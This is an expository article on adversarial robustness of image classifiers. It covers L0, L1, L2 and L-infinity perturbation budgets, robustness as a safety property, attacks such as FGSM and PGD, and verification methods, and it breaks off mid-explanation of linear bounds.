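# Adversarial robustness as a safety property: L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbation budgets

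## Classifiers, adversarial examples, norms and safety properties

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving an acceptable answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "7". Whether a classifier is robust depends on which alterations count as slight. Researchers usually decide this by setting a budget, a number that caps the size of the change. Robustness is then the claim that the classifier gives an acceptable answer for every altered input within the budget. Computer scientists call claims of this form "safety properties" and have developed methods for proving them.

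### Images, scores and margins

A classifier receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. Each picture in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes such a picture as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one intensity per pixel. Colour takes three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, has 3,072 entries. Each image is then a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. A change to the image, or perturbation, is the arrow from the old point to the new one.

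The classifier is a function that turns this vector into one score per class, and the class with the largest score becomes the label. Neural networks usually finally pass the raw scores through softmax, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read those numbers as probabilities or "confidence". Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

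The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores a photo 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck", the label is "cat" and the margin is 0.5. If the photo is then altered, the label stays "cat" as long as the "cat" score is higher than every other score, and it changes once the "cat" score minus the highest other score drops below zero. Much of the work on robustness tries to determine how low this difference can go.

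### Adversarial examples

The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every entry of the vector up or down by 0.007, a change that corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file and is too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

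Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label, and they report finding a hardly visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, a network called AlexNet labelled all the altered images "ostrich". The paper appeared in December 2013, but later work often dates the discovery to 2014.

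That date applies only to deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that the field began then. They trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. On one small MNIST network, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of only 0.058 per pixel to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 produced an error rate of 0%. Adversarial examples lie in pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so a tester who tries a million noisy copies and finds no error has learned little about the worst case.

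Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples using only a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the input's entries. If the input has n entries, the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker moves each entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score increases by ε × m × n. With 3,072 entries and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, moving each entry by just 0.007 increases the score by about 2.15. The change is this large because the attacker's steps all move the score in the same direction, whereas the effects of random steps would mostly cancel out.

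From here on, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within an allowed budget so that the model gives a wrong or different answer. The budget comes from a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes an attacker who has the complete network, including its parameters.

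### Four ways to measure a change

"By how much" needs a ruler, and four are in common use. Each takes the perturbation vector and returns one number. Three of them come from a single formula for the size of a vector v,

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with p = 1, p = 2, and the limit as p grows without end. The fourth, L0, simply counts the entries that are not zero. Take a perturbation of four entries, (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

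| Measure | Rule | Size of (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | Inputs within budget, in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the entries that changed | 2 | a cross, for a budget of one entry |
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | a diamond |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | a disc |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute change | 0.4 | a square |

The last column describes norm balls. A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from a given input, in a stated norm, is within the budget. For an image with only two pixels, the L-infinity ball with budget ε is a square with sides of length 2ε, parallel to the axes, since each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the other. The L2 ball is a disc of radius ε. The L1 ball is a square rotated by 45 degrees, with its corners on the axes because an attacker who changes only one pixel can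 change it by the full ε.

For the same ε, the L1 diamond fits inside the L2 disc, which fits inside the L-infinity square. The shapes differ modestly in size in two dimensions, but the gap grows with the number of entries. If every entry of a 784-entry image moves by ε, the L-infinity size is ε, the L2 size is 28ε and the L1 size is 784ε. A budget of 0.3 therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values from 0 to 1, while other authors use 0 to 255.

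Unlike the other budgets, the L0 budget k is always a whole number. With k = 1 in two dimensions, the allowed inputs form two lines that cross at the original image and are bounded only by the permitted range of pixel values. Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) still leaves two non-zero entries. Most papers still use the term "L0 norm".

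L0 is also ambiguous on colour images, because it may count pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Under that rule, a budget of one lets an attacker change all three values of a pixel, which would take three units of a budget counted in colour values. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values, so two papers that both report "k = 10" may have allowed different amounts of change.

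None of these norms was designed to match human vision. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure captures perceptual similarity perfectly, and they decline to judge which is best.

### Safety and liveness

The term "safety property" goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Lamport wanted proofs for programs that run several processes at once, because such programs have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively. He distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

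For a program that sorts a list of names, "it never stops with the names out of order" is a safety property, and "it eventually stops" is a liveness property. A user wants both, and neither implies the other. For example, a program stuck in an endless loop satisfies the safety property but is useless because it never stops.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state), and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening part of it cannot be continued into a run that satisfies the property. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run that satisfies the property. They also proved that every property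 is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The program stops with the names in order" combines the two claims above.

The practical difference lies in what counts as evidence. One finished list with Smith ahead of Jones refutes the sorting program's safety property for good. Watching the program run for a week doesn't refute "it eventually stops", since it might stop a minute later. (Put a deadline on it, "it stops within one minute", and the claim becomes a safety property, because a clock can catch the violation.)

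Albarghouthi treats a neural network as a graph of arithmetic operations without loops, so an image classifier always finishes after a fixed number of steps and automatically satisfies the liveness requirement. The remaining safety requirement, formalized in the next section, is that the classifier never returns an unacceptable label for an allowed input. A single adversarial example is a finite counterexample showing that the classifier violates this requirement.

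"Safety" here is a term of logic and does not mean freedom from harm. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input under every budget, because its answer never changes, but it would be unsafe to use in a car. Some writers use the term differently. Albarghouthi's introductory list of desirable properties has separate entries for "robustness" and "safety", and his examples of safety are a factory robot that must keep to a speed limit and an aircraft that must turn away from an intruder. In Lamport's sense, all of these are safety properties, and they differ only in which bad thing must never happen.

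### Attacks and proofs

An attack searches the ball for a counterexample, an input that the network labels differently from the original. Finding one disproves the robustness property, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If the attack finds none, the property may be true or the search may have been too weak.

A network can seem robust because the attacks used to test it miss adversarial examples that exist, as happened with defensive distillation. This method trains a second network on the softened output scores of a first one, and early tests found that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks for L0, L2 and L-infinity and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks.

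A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for every allowed input. It takes the network, a condition on the inputs (the precondition, such as "within 0.1 of this image at every pixel") and a condition on the output (the postcondition, such as "same label as this image"). The attacker's knowledge does not affect the proof, because it does not change whether the ball contains an input that violates the postcondition.

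The ball contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so verifiers analyze the whole set at once. One family of methods writes every operation in the network as an equation or inequality, adds the condition that the label has changed, and passes them all to a solver. If no solution exists, the property is proved, and any solution is a counterexample. Such a verifier is complete, meaning that it will always prove or disprove the property, given enough time. It can take very long because of the ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so 50 of them can give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that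 no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but is not guaranteed to reach a decision. A common technique is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values for all inputs in the set. If the lower limit on the margin is above zero, the property is proved. However, the limits can be too loose to prove a true property. Suppose an input x may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, two nodes each copy it, and the margin is the first copy minus the second plus 0.5. The true margin is always 0.5. A method that keeps only the limits of each node does not record that the two copies are equal, so it computes a margin between −0.5 and 1.5 and returns "unknown". Meng and colleagues point out that this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

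Either kind of verifier must also be sound, meaning it never passes a property that is false. Attacks don't guarantee this, so a property counts as proved only if a sound verifier has passed it. Even a verifier that is sound in theory can miss a violation in practice, because computers round their arithmetic. Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that took rounding into account.

Papers usually report results over a whole test set, where each approach gives a different figure. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated set of attacks. It is an upper estimate of true robustness, since a stronger attack could lower it. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and a verifier has proved robust for a stated budget. It is a lower bound. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, attacks break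 30 of those, and a verifier proves 50 robust. Robust accuracy is then 65%, certified accuracy is 50%, and the true figure lies between them. Settling the remaining 15 images, which have been neither broken nor proved robust, requires a better attack or a more precise verifier.

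## Stating adversarial robustness as a safety property

To prove that a classifier is robust, a researcher first has to write the claim in symbols. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, did this with four ingredients:

- f is the model, a function from inputs to outputs.
- T(x; c) is a transformation, which turns an input x into a changed input. The parameter c sets the kind and amount of change.
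- C is the set of parameter values that the attacker may choose from.
- P is a checker, which returns "true" for an acceptable output and "false" for any other.

A model f is locally safe at an input x if P(f(T(x; c))) is true for every c in C. For example, if x is a photo of a dog and T is rotation, then c is an angle, C might be every angle from −2 to 2 degrees, and P is true if the label is still "dog". A single angle that produces "wolf" refutes the claim, so local safety is a safety property in Lamport's sense.

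The framework concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Pei and colleagues argue that nobody can write down what each neuron ought to compute, and that a complete specification of good driving would mean recreating the logic of a human driver. It is much easier to require that a car steer about the same way on the same road in different light. The template also fits speech recognition (T adds background noise), translation (T swaps in synonyms) and malware detection (T disguises the code without changing what it does).

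Pei and colleagues use two versions of the checker. In k-safe classification, the top label for the changed image must be among the k highest-scoring labels for the original. With k = 1, the label may not change. With k = 5, a change from "tabby" to "tiger cat" is acceptable if "tiger cat" was in the original top five. In t-safe regression, which applies to models that return a number, the output for the changed input must lie within t of the output for the original. A steering angle that moves from 10 to 13 degrees passes with t = 5 and fails with t = 2.

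Adversarial robustness is the case T(x; c) = x + c. The parameter c is now the perturbation itself, a vector with as many entries as the image, and C contains every c whose size is within the budget:

C = {c : ‖c‖ ≤ ε}.

Switching from L-infinity to L2, L1 or L0 changes how that definition measures distance, so the four budgets give properties of the same form that differ only in C, with f, T and P unchanged. A proof for one C also covers any smaller C inside it. A proof for L-infinity at ε therefore also holds for L2 and L1 at the same ε, but a proof for L2 or L1 does not necessarily hold for L-infinity.

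Because pixel values have limits, C should also exclude any c that would push an entry outside the permitted range. Pei and colleagues write the bound with a strict "<", while many others write "≤". The difference hardly matters for L1, L2 and L-infinity, but with an L0 bound of one, "<" permits no change and "≤" permits one changed entry.

### A worked example

Suppose an input has four entries, each between −1 and 1, and the original input is x = (0, 0, 0, 0). The classifier has two classes, and its margin is linear:

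margin(x) = 2 + w·x, with w = (3, −2, 1, 0.5).

Here, w·x = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄. The margin at the original input is 2. The attacker picks a c from C to make the margin as small as possible, and the label stays the same if the margin is above zero for every c in C.

| Budget | Attacker's best c | Largest loss of margin | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625 | 0.375 |
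| L2, 0.5 | about (−0.40, 0.26, −0.13, −0.07) | 0.5 × √14.25 ≈ 1.89 | about 0.11 |
| L1, 0.6 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.2 |
| L0, one entry | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 |

Under L-infinity, the attacker can change every entry by up to 0.25, and moves each one by the full amount against the sign of its weight. The absolute weights sum to 3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5, so the loss is 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.625. Under L1, the entries share one budget, so the attacker uses all of it on the entry with the largest absolute weight, where each unit of change causes a loss of 3. Under L2, the best direction is directly opposite to w, and the loss is 0.5 times the Euclidean length of w.

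One formula covers these three budgets. The largest loss is ε × ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of w·c over all c of size at most 1. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. (The estimate ε × m × n that Goodfellow and colleagues used for linear scores is the L-infinity case, since m × n is the sum of the absolute weights.)

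L0 is not a norm and has no dual. The loss of 3 under L0 comes from the limits of the domain, since the attacker can push the first entry only as far as −1. If entries had no limits, changing one entry could reduce the margin without limit.

The property fails only under the L0 budget here, but this result depends on the budget sizes chosen. The margin would reach zero at an L-infinity budget of about 0.31, an L2 budget of about 0.53 or an L1 budget of about 0.67. A smaller single-entry change, (−0.7, 0, 0, 0), gives a margin of −0.1 and lies outside the other three sets in the table.

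For a linear classifier, the formula is exact, so no further verification is needed. In a ReLU network, the effective weights depend on which ReLUs are on, which varies across the ball, so the formula holds only within a region where no ReLU switches.

### What a verifier receives

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, describe a query as a search for one input that meets both the precondition and the postcondition. To check robustness, the user therefore enters the postcondition negated. For the L-infinity row of the table the query is:

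−0.25 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 0.25 for i = 1, 2, 3, 4, and 2 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ ≤ 0.

No input satisfies all of these, so the property holds. (Ties count as violations in this version, because a margin of exactly zero leaves the label undecided.)

VNN-LIB, a standard format for such queries, also combines input constraints with a negated output condition. Version 2.0 was released on 14 December 2025, according to an announcement on vnn-list, a mailing list for neural network verification researchers.

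With more than two classes, the negated condition becomes a list of alternatives. An MNIST query with an L-infinity budget has 1,568 input inequalities, two for each of the 784 pixels. Its output condition is that at least one of the nine other digits scores as high as the original digit.

The choice of norm affects which kinds of solver can handle the query. An L-infinity ball can be written as a set of linear inequalities, and so can an L1 ball if the user adds one helper variable per entry for its absolute change. The L2 condition c₁² + … + cₙ² ≤ ε² is quadratic. An L0 budget of one entry means a separate query for each entry, since any one of them might change.

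Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, showed that checking that the label cannot change is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under L-infinity. Membership in co-NP means that a violation always has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate lists which ReLUs are on and which output condition fails. Finding the right list is hard, but once it is fixed, the network is linear and a linear-programming solver can confirm that a violating input exists.

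Wurm's argument for membership also covers L1, but not L2, where the conditions are not linear. Wurm also shows that the L2 problem is at least as hard as the other two.

### Rival definitions

"The label stays the same" is one of several output conditions in use. Casadio and colleagues collected four from the literature on training robust networks. Each must hold for every input x within ε of a given input x̂.

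| Definition | Requirement for every x within ε of x̂ |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | the true class has a probability above η |
| Standard robustness | the outputs for x and x̂ differ by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the outputs for x and x̂ differ by at most L times the distance from x to x̂ |

The t-safe regression of Pei and colleagues is standard robustness for a model with a single output. Their k-safe classification with k = 1 is close to the classification robustness of Casadio and colleagues, but it compares the model's label for the perturbed input with its label for the original input rather than with the true label.

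Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the output moves at most L times as far as the input, and the input moves at most ε, then the output moves at most εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to jump by δ arbitrarily close to x̂, so the ratio of output change to input change can exceed any fixed L.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5, since two classes cannot both have more than half the probability. With η = 0.4 the implication fails because the true class could have probability 0.45 and another class 0.5.

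No definition in either pair implies one in the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with a network that assigns a probability of 51% to the label 7 for an ambiguous digit. If a small perturbation raises that probability to 91%, the label stays the same and classification robustness holds, but standard robustness with a small δ fails because the output has moved by 40 percentage points. If the perturbation instead lowers the probability to 49% and the label changes to 9, classification robustness fails and standard robustness holds. For a clear digit at 85%, the definitions tend to agree because only a large drop in confidence can change the label.

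They also measured how far apart the definitions lie in practice. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, each time with a penalty for breaking a different definition. Then they used a verifier called Marabou to count how many of 200 test images satisfied each definition at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, with δ = 10 and L = 10:

| Training | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
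|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| With strong classification penalty | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| With standard penalty | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| With Lipschitz penalty | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

The network in the last row satisfies standard robustness on every image, but its label is safe on only about a third of them. Its scores can range from −100 to 100, and a change of 10 is often enough to give another class the highest score. The gap was wider on a set of German traffic signs, where standard robustness held for 97% of images and the label was safe for 4.5%.

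The column of zeros needs careful reading because some of the difference between the last two columns comes from the numbers chosen, not from the definitions. At a distance of 0.1, L = 10 permits the output to move by 1, which is ten times stricter than δ = 10.

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions. They prefer to train with the Lipschitz penalty and verify standard robustness. They grant that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret, because it has no second parameter. A requirement that probabilities move at most twice as far as pixels, for example, is hard to interpret.

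The choice of definition matters less to someone building a verifier, because Wurm shows that a tool for one definition can often check another if the user rewrites the network. To check standard robustness under L-infinity with a tool that only compares labels, the user builds a larger network that computes every difference between the outputs for x and x̂, in both directions, and adds an output fixed at δ. This fixed output is the highest, or tied for highest, exactly when no difference exceeds δ.

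### One input or all inputs

Every definition so far concerns the neighbourhood of one input. A proof for one photo of a dog is no evidence that the classifier is robust on the next photo, and most inputs to a deployed classifier have not been verified. Global robustness extends the property to the whole domain by requiring that any two inputs x and y at distance at most ε receive the same label.

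The two claims differ in the evidence that refutes them. For local robustness the tester already knows the label of the original image, so one run of the network on an altered image can settle the matter. For global robustness no single run can. If the network labels some image "cat", that alone contradicts nothing, because the claim concerns how two answers compare. A refutation needs a pair of runs, and computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a 2-safety property. (The 2 counts runs. It has nothing to do with the k in "k-safe classification".)

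A verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and treat a pair of runs as a single run of a network twice the size, which is a familiar problem. This takes a lot of computation, and the inputs range over a whole domain instead of a small ball. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools for local robustness scale to thousands of neurons, while earlier work on the confidence-based version of global robustness described below had only handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs.

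A more serious difficulty is that no useful classifier satisfies global robustness in its plain form. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, fading an image labelled "cat" into one labelled "dog" in 100 equal steps changes each pixel by at most 0.01 per step. The classifier's label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so it changes at some step, and the two images on either side of that step violate global robustness at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The argument works for any two classes and any positive budget, given enough steps, so only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be globally robust.

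Wurm notes that a classifier can use both labels and still pass if two classes tie for the highest score throughout a strip at least ε wide and either label counts as correct there. Such functions exist in theory, but Wurm considers them very artificial and unlikely to result from ordinary training.

The usual fix is to ignore pairs near the boundary, where confidence tends to be low. Athavale and colleagues compare two ways to do this. In the asymmetric version, if the network labels x with confidence above a threshold τ, every y within ε of x must get the same label. In the symmetric version, which they introduce, the labels must agree only if the network's confidence exceeds τ for both x and y. In their example, a network labels a photo "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels are changed. With τ = 80%, this violates the asymmetric property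 but not the symmetric one. They consider that acceptable if the system rejects answers below 80% or passes them to a person.

The asymmetric property implies the symmetric one at the same threshold or a higher one. The panda example from Goodfellow and colleagues shows a failure that the symmetric property allows. GoogLeNet labeled the original image "panda" with confidence below 80% and the perturbed image "gibbon" with confidence above 80%. At τ = 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. A system that rejects answers below that threshold would have rejected the correct label and accepted the wrong one.

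Athavale and colleagues presented the TwoSafe verifier in June 2026. It runs bound propagation on both copies and also bounds the difference between them, which preserves the information that the two inputs are close together. The team tested it on four small networks, with a two-hour limit per query and confidence thresholds of 0.6 or higher. The last two columns give the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved the property.

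| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school outcomes | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The most impressive entry is the activity network, which uses sensor readings to determine whether a person is walking or standing. The proof covers the network's entire normalised input space, where every input is between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.001, the asymmetric proofs took under three seconds. At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property.

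The aircraft result is weaker than it looks. Three of the five inputs vary over a range of 0.08 or less, so the "global" guarantee covers only a thin slab of the domain. A confidence-based guarantee also holds trivially if the network never reaches the confidence threshold anywhere in that domain. Athavale and colleagues warn of this, and the aircraft network is the only one for which their quick check found no confident input.

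Another way to avoid the boundary problem is to bound the change in a score rather than the label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that a chosen output differ by at most δ for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in L-infinity. This extends standard robustness to pairs of inputs, and an ordinary classifier can satisfy it because scores, unlike labels, can change gradually.

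The tool SABRE starts from the bounds of an existing verifier called RaVeN. If these are too loose to decide whether the property holds, SABRE splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound. It splits on the sign of the difference between the two runs at a neuron, whereas earlier tools split on the sign of the neuron's input.

RaVeN alone settled 115 of 817 problems, and SABRE settled another 204. Two versions that split on individual neurons settled 93 and 98 beyond RaVeN's 115. On CIFAR-10, however, SABRE settled only 23 problems, while the other two settled 28 and 31. The deficit came from the smallest perturbations, at ε = 1/256, where SABRE settled 5 problems and the other two settled 16 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on differences helps less when the differences are small, and that the CIFAR-10 network has unusually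 many ReLUs whose state the bounds don't determine.

Even with SABRE, about 60% of the problems remained unresolved, and because the method is incomplete, more time would not necessarily resolve them. The image problems were also much narrower than the everyday meaning of "global" suggests. Each covered only pairs of images within 2/256 to 12/256 of a seed image at every pixel, a slightly larger neighbourhood of one picture.

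### Limits of the definition

The constant classifier, which labels every image "cat", passes nearly all of these tests. It satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0, and it is one of the few functions globally robust without any relaxation. But it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes, so a robustness figure means little without the model's accuracy.

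A useful classifier can also be robust on inputs it misclassifies. Suppose a network labels a stop sign "speed limit" with a margin so large that no perturbation within the budget changes this wrong label. A verifier that compares new labels with the original one will correctly report the network as robust at that image, and the large margin makes this easy to prove.

Comparing with the true label removes this problem. The misclassified stop sign then fails even without a perturbation, since c = 0 is always in C, and the constant classifier passes only on images of the class it always predicts. Certified accuracy uses this comparison. But the check needs a true label for every image, so it can be run on a labelled test set but not on what a car's camera sees on the road.

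Casadio and colleagues argue that the robustness penalty used in training should compare against the network's current output rather than the true label. Ordinary training already penalizes wrong answers. A robustness penalty based on true labels penalizes them again, including on images where the network is wrong but stable, so the engineer can no longer tell how much weight accuracy and robustness each carry.

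Neither version helps if the budget is too large for the data. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. That grey image is within the budget of every cat and every dog in the test set but can have only one label, so no classifier can be robust at both a correctly labelled cat and a correctly labelled dog. The same conflict arises at smaller budgets whenever two images with different true labels lie within 2ε of each other, because some image is then within ε of both. Casadio and colleagues call such a specification logically inconsistent, and this inconsistency is their main reason for avoiding the classification definitions on datasets with many borderline images.

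## The L-infinity budget: limiting the largest change

An L-infinity budget of ε lets each entry xᵢ of an image vary independently from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, within the permitted pixel range, so the allowed inputs form a box. Under L1 or L2, by contrast, all the entries share one budget.

This independence explains most of L-infinity's popularity. An attacker can work out the best small step one entry at a time. A verifier that uses bound propagation needs a lower and an upper limit for each input entry, and these limits describe the L-infinity box exactly. For an L2 ball, they describe a larger box that also contains many inputs outside the budget.

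Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and to 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. These budgets are conventions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attack, uses them for its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet L-infinity rankings, which makes results from different papers comparable. Researchers who want to prove that a classifier is robust often use 1/255 or 2/255.

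### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Attacks on this budget try to raise the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y less probability. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(x, y), has one entry per input entry, and gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as xᵢ rises. For a small change c,

L(x + c, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁c₁ + g₂c₂ + … + gₙcₙ.

As with the linear classifier in the previous section, the attacker does best by moving every entry by the full ε, here in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues turned the panda into a gibbon:

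x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

FGSM needs only one gradient. However, the approximation behind it can fail once a ReLU switches. Take a network with two inputs, an original input of (0.5, 0.5), a budget of 0.1 and

margin(x) = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At the original input, both ReLUs receive zero. Common software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and FGSM returns the original input, where the margin is 0.3. But at (0.6, 0.4), a corner of the box, the margin is only 0.1.

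Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids this trap by starting at a random point in the box and taking many small steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))).

The clip operation moves any entry outside its interval to the nearest end. Suppose the attacker uses the negative of the margin as the loss, sets α to 0.04 and happens to start at (0.52, 0.47). The first step leads to (0.56, 0.43), where the margin is 0.17. The second leads to (0.60, 0.39), which clip moves to (0.60, 0.40), where the margin is 0.1. No point in the box has a lower margin, but PGD can't prove that, no matter how many times the attacker restarts it.

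PGD also leaves several choices to the tester, such as the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices make a weak network look robust. AutoAttack removes most of these choices. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune, which researchers widely accept as a strong test. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last tries random square patches without using gradients. This last attack matters because some defences make gradients useless without making the network robust. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

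### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The robustness of the models on RobustBench comes mostly from adversarial training, in which engineers attack the training images during training and train the network on the altered versions. This tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Papers on new defences rarely report the size of this drop, so in July 2026 Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The last two columns show the mean shortfall in percentage points.

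| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Shortfall from best ordinary model | Shortfall from matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but 100 classes. The remaining 20 models are tested on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, where the matched shortfall is only 3.5 points.

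The averages include many old models. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, the large network MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model. The error rates are therefore 6.4% and 0.5%, so the robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unattacked images. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest shortfall, at 4.27 points. The newest models in Bunzel's lists date from 2024.

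The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because that model also has a different design and often better training. The matched comparison is fairer but rough. For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel used a related architecture because no ordinary result existed for the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 shortfall drops to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 shortfall rises slightly to 7.9. On ImageNet, one robust model even beats its matched baseline, by 0.39 points. Some of the ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, though better recipes exist for the same architectures, so the real shortfall there is probably somewhat higher than 8.5 points.

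### Interval bounds, linear bounds, branch and bound

For the two-input network above, a verifier has to show that the margin never reaches zero.

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to try. It pushes the limits of the box through the network one operation at a time:

1. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
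3. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

A lower limit of −0.1 proves nothing, so the answer is "unknown". The calculation assumes both ReLUs can return 0.2 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

Linear bounds keep more information. The verifier encloses each ReLU between two straight lines in its input u. If u ranges from l (below zero) to h (above zero), then

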